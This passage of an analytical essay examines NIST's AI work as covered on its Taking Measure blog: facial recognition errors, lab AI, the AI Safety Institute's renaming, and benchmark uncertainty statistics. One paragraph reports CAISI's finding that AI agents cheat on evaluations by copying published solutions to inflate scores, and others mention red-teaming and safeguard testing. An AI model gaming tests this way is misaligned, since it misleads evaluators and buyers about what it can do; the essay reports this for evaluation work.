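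An average rate also doesn't show which people the software works worst for. Slides that NIST presented in 2025 illustrate mix-ups between twins and siblings with photos of Ngan and her sister, which one commercial algorithm falsely matched at a setting that should produce fewer than one false match in two million. Ngan writes that a 2019 NIST report found many algorithms less effective for some demographic groups, and that NIST has since added such results to its public rankings. She gives no figures and doesn't say which of the two errors was more common in those groups, the detail that matters most to someone worried about a wrongful arrest.

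Ngan reports that none of the algorithms her team tested caught every presentation attack. The attacks ranged from wearing an N95 mask to holding up a photo of someone else. Such failures are easier to report when the product is someone else's. Beaucage, describing his own laboratory, doesn't mention a recipe that went wrong.

### When an experiment can settle the matter

Hattrick-Simpers wants scientists to trust AI predictions "enough to try them out". That low standard is reasonable because a bad prediction wastes only a sample and a little of his laboratory's time. Ngan uses "trust" differently when she tells readers not to give their biometric data to an app they don't trust. She is referring to what the company might do with the data, which doesn't depend on the app's error rate.

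The lending decisions that Vassilev wrote about are harder to check than predictions about coatings. The robots in Hattrick-Simpers's title could help scientists learn when to trust a model of corrosion, because NIST's robot can make a coating that the model rated poorly to see whether the model was right. This approach offers little to loan applicants, because a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The bank could find out by lending to some of the people it expects to default, but that would be expensive for the bank and possibly ruinous for them. Even then, the conflict between definitions of fairness would remain.

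The latest known example of applied AI on the blog is a post by Ram Sriram, which was out by April 22, 2026, when a manufacturing website reposted it. His colleagues use AI to predict which lab-grown cells will work best as implants in a stem cell treatment that he may want one day. NIST's *Applied SI* gives the figures that he leaves out. The researchers trained the AI to use microscope images of the cells to predict the results of two standard laboratory tests, and it was right for 35 of 36 test sets. That is 97 percent, but with so few sets the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 85 to 99.9 percent.

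The laboratory tests measure the tissue's electrical resistance and a protein that its cells release. Both are stand-ins for what a patient cares about, being able to see. Sriram writes that the work led to a treatment that the Food and Drug Administration approved and that has succeeded in patients, though NIST's summary of the project mentions neither the approval nor the success. Researchers can compare the AI's predictions with the laboratory tests right away, but they need much longer to learn whether an implant has preserved someone's sight.

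## Where NIST reports on AI safety and model evaluation

*Taking Measure* covers NIST's robots, plastics and facial recognition tests, but has very little about its tests of the most advanced AI models. The only post known to name the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which NIST set up to do that testing, is *A Look Back at the Past 3 Years' Accomplishments*, NIST director Locascio's farewell of December 23, 2024. It mentions the institute once, in a list with the AI RMF and the NIST AI Innovation Lab.

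AI takes up three of the post's 35 paragraphs. Locascio recalls that ChatGPT did not exist when she became director, and that AI models have since brought "both excitement and concern". She writes that NIST is helping people get the most from AI while promoting its safe and effective use. She also says that NIST's laboratories use AI in their own research and that the agency plans to launch an institute for AI in manufacturing in 2025. She does not explain what the AI Safety Institute does, which models it has tested or what it found.

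She had told NIST's advisory committee much more two months earlier. Her slides, *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (Locascio, 2024), list agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on safety research and testing, draft guidelines against the misuse of powerful models, and an upcoming meeting of AI safety institutes from around the world. A White House memorandum on national security had also given AISI 180 days to test at least two frontier models (the most capable ones) before their release. One sentence about those tests would have told general readers why the institute existed, though a farewell that also had to cover hurricanes, computer chips and the redefinition of the second had little room for detail.

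### From AISI to CAISSI

AISI's goals in those slides were to "advance the science of AI safety", address the risks of advanced AI, and produce tests and guidelines for developing it safely. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Craig Burkhardt, then NIST's acting director, told the advisory committee in *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025) that CAISI would stay within NIST and be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI and for research on "harnessing and securing" its potential. The national security memorandum had already made AISI the main contact for companies on testing frontier models.

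By March 2026 CAISI had five aims, which NIST presented to the same committee. They were to support the adoption of AI across the US economy, make conditions abroad favorable to American AI, track competition with China, support secure deployment, and protect American AI from adversaries. None of them mentions safety or harm to the public. But much of CAISI's testing resembled AISI's. It worked with other federal agencies to check models for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. Its agreements with frontier labs gave it access to models before and after release, and the labs waived their terms of service so its staff could try to get past the safeguards.

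NIST's web page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has the center's new name as its title but gives no date or reason for the change. The likely reason is the executive order of September 29, 2026, on the term "super intelligence". NIST last edited its AI topic page, which now has that term as its title, the day after the order, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the center's new name on October 12. The order kept the existing legal definition of AI, as Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported, so the new name doesn't mean that the center has stopped testing ordinary chatbots to focus on machines smarter than people.

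The center's duties hardly changed either. CAISSI is to make voluntary agreements with AI developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, look for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, reproduced CAISI's earlier list of duties. The last items on that list match CAISSI's almost word for word, except that the earlier list has "AI" instead of "SI" and mentions the Information Technology Laboratory instead of "NIST staff".

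The word "demonstrable" in CAISI's remit could matter more than the center's name. The center is to focus on "demonstrable risks", and NIST's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A tester can demonstrate that a model helps someone break into a computer, but it is much harder to demonstrate a danger that would arise only in a more capable model, or only after millions of people had used one. NIST introduces its examples with "such as", so the center can study other risks too.

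### The CAISI Research Blog

The center's staff have their own blog, which still has the old name. The index page, NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*, lists four posts, which cover red-teaming competitions (in which people attack AI models to find their weaknesses), AI tools for reading test records, measurement science, and cheating. The blog is intended for developers, users and independent evaluators who need to know how far they can rely on a test. At least one post went out under the center's name, since the byline on a reprint is "CAISI @ NIST". A collective byline leaves little room for personal details like the gene mutation and fake mustache that Sriram and Ngan mention on *Taking Measure*.

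The post on cheating, from December 2025, is about AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. CAISI found that agents try to cheat on standard evaluations to score higher. In an invented example, an agent takes a test of 100 programming problems, solves 60 of them, and finds published solutions to another 15 on the internet. It scores 75, but a company that wants new software written should care about the 60 it solved itself. The score doesn't show how many solutions were copied, so an evaluator has to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did, and there may be thousands of them. CAISI therefore built AI tools to search transcripts, which the later post covers. These tools need checking too, because they can miss cheating or mistake honest work for it.

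CAISI's post on measurement science is the closest to Tabassi's post on generative AI, because both argue that people cannot yet measure AI well enough. Quality Digest reprinted the CAISI post in January 2026 as *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. Tabassi's title refers instead to "Minimizing Harms". She writes for people worried about deepfakes and bullying, and argues from comparisons with social media and from her own work on fingerprints. CAISI writes for people who already run evaluations, draws on open questions from its own projects, and names "American companies and consumers" as the beneficiaries.

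CAISI's doubt about whether many current tests are valid is also more serious than Tabassi's question about whether companies test their models properly. General readers who see benchmark scores in the news would benefit from knowing about it, but NIST published it on the blog for specialists.

### What a benchmark score can tell a buyer

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), by Andrew Keller and five colleagues, deals with one part of this problem. NIST's *Search Publications* page dates the report to February 17, 2026. As Jamison (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the report distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.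 The best estimate of both may be the same number, but the uncertainty is different.

Suppose a benchmark has *n* questions and the model tries each one *k* times. Its answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it has some probability *p* of getting a given question right. Let *W* be the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the questions, which measures the luck involved in each attempt. Let *B* be the variance of *p* from one question to another, which measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. The standard errors are then approximately

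benchmark accuracy: √(*W*/*nk*)

generalized accuracy: √(*B*/*n* + *W*/*nk*)

The extra term is there because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. It doesn't belong in the formula for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed.

In an invented example, a model tries each of 100 questions 10 times. It has a 90 percent chance of answering each of 60 easy questions correctly and a 30 percent chance on each of 40 hard ones, so its expected score is 66 percent. The average variance within questions, *W*, is 0.138, and the variance between questions, *B*, is 0.0864. The 95 percent margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 6.2 points for generalized accuracy.

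For a hospital that will only buy a model with at least 62 percent accuracy, the relevant range is 59.8 to 72.2 percent, because its staff will ask their own questions rather than the 100 on the benchmark. The model may therefore not be good enough, although the hospital might be satisfied if it saw only the range for the benchmark questions, 63.7 to 68.3 percent.

More attempts at the same questions would not help the hospital much. With 100 attempts per question, the margin for benchmark accuracy falls to 0.7 points, but the margin for generalized accuracy only falls to 5.8. Using 400 questions of the same kind with 10 attempts each would halve the original margin for generalized accuracy to 3.1 points. An evaluator who mistakenly treated the original 1,000 answers as answers to 1,000 unrelated questions would get a margin of 2.9 points, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and less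 than half the correct margin for generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues favor generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that can estimate an AI model's ability and the difficulty of each question together. The method usually treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. Jamison notes that it can estimate uncertainty more precisely "when correctly specified". That condition matters because the invented questions fall into two clumps, easy and hard, which a single bell curve would describe badly. None of these formulas can correct for a benchmark whose questions are unlike the hospital's, or for an agent that looked up the answers.

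### Whether the center is still publishing

The Associated Press reported on November 8, 2026, that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had "stopped publishing its research". The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that members of Congress began asking in August why the center no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

That is too broad a description of the center's work. NIST has a news item on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on August 14. It has also issued guidance under the new name on handling incidents during AI training and testing and, after the AP story, on measuring uplift.

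In the center's news listing, the only models named in evaluation summaries since June 2025 are Chinese ones, from DeepSeek and Z.ai. (The summary of a joint project with the UK's AI Security Institute names no model.) This is at least partly because most of these Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and test them, while American labs give CAISI privileged access under agreements that provide for sharing results confidentially. This arrangement may get the government better access, and it lets a lab fix a weakness before attackers hear of it. But the public then has to rely on the lab's own account of how the model did, which Tabassi complained about in 2023.

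The center's independence is also in doubt. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST has been filling in. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had been asked to report to the White House informally. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress unwelcome findings. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring more attention and money to the center, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. Both could happen, but more funding would do little for public trust if nobody outside the government saw the center's results.

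### The AI Action Plan and NIST's choice of words

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, recommends more than 90 actions, over 25 of which name NIST. It asks the agency to advance the science of evaluating AI, maintain tests for national security risks, help other federal agencies run their own evaluations, and measure how much AI raises productivity in fields such as health care and agriculture. It also asks NIST to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. This is reasonable to test, but a study of only Chinese models would not show whether an American model favors its own government's views.

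NIST has acted on some of these requests faster than on others. The plan called for work on responding to AI failures. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) was still outlining the problem in May 2026, and the center had published guidance by late November.

The AI RMF revision that the plan called for has been slower. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised framework as a future product, and there is no sign that it had published one by the end of November, 16 months after the request. NIST's AI topic page still links to the current framework, along with a concept note for a companion guide on "trustworthy AI" in critical infrastructure. The plan does not list bias or fairness as such among the references to remove, so it is unclear whether the revised framework will still count managing harmful bias as part of trustworthy AI.

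The change in vocabulary is easiest to see in names and stated goals:

| | October 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing body | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI, then CAISSI |
| Its stated goals | The science of AI safety, and the risks of advanced AI | Adoption, secure deployment, and competition with China |
| Group of outside partners | US AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium |
| International group | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science |

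The word "safety" has disappeared from every row, but NIST was already emphasizing innovation in 2024, when Locascio's slides presented its AI work as a way of "promoting AI innovation", with adoption as one of its goals. The wording has changed much more at the center than in the rest of NIST, and the agency still uses the language of risk and trust in some places. In January 2026, NIST (2026) still described the AI RMF as a way to manage risks to "individuals, organizations, and society", and in March the Information Technology Laboratory's first aim was to change how people measure trustworthiness.

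### Why *Taking Measure* has so little on this work

The new names, goals and instructions are on record, but there is no record of why the blog publishes one post and not another, and it would be a mistake to infer the reasons from the policy. The dates also count against a political explanation. AI safety was a priority of the administration in power for most of the year that the stored feed covers, and even then the titles and summaries didn't mention AISI. The count ends before CAISI existed, so it can't show whether the blog has treated the new center differently.

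A more innocent explanation is that evaluators need details that would bore most *Taking Measure* readers, and a small staff with its own specialist blog has little reason to write everything twice. AISI was already publishing this way in January 2025, with a technical blog post on hijacking AI agents.

This is why the center publishes its methods where it does, but it doesn't account for the lack of a simpler version. *Taking Measure* has explained quantum dots and the two kinds of error in fingerprint matching, and the difference between a margin of 2.3 points and one of 6.2 is no harder to explain. Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle, because most of the blog's scientists write about their own experiments, including what surprised them, and CAISI's staff can hardly do that with a company's unreleased model.
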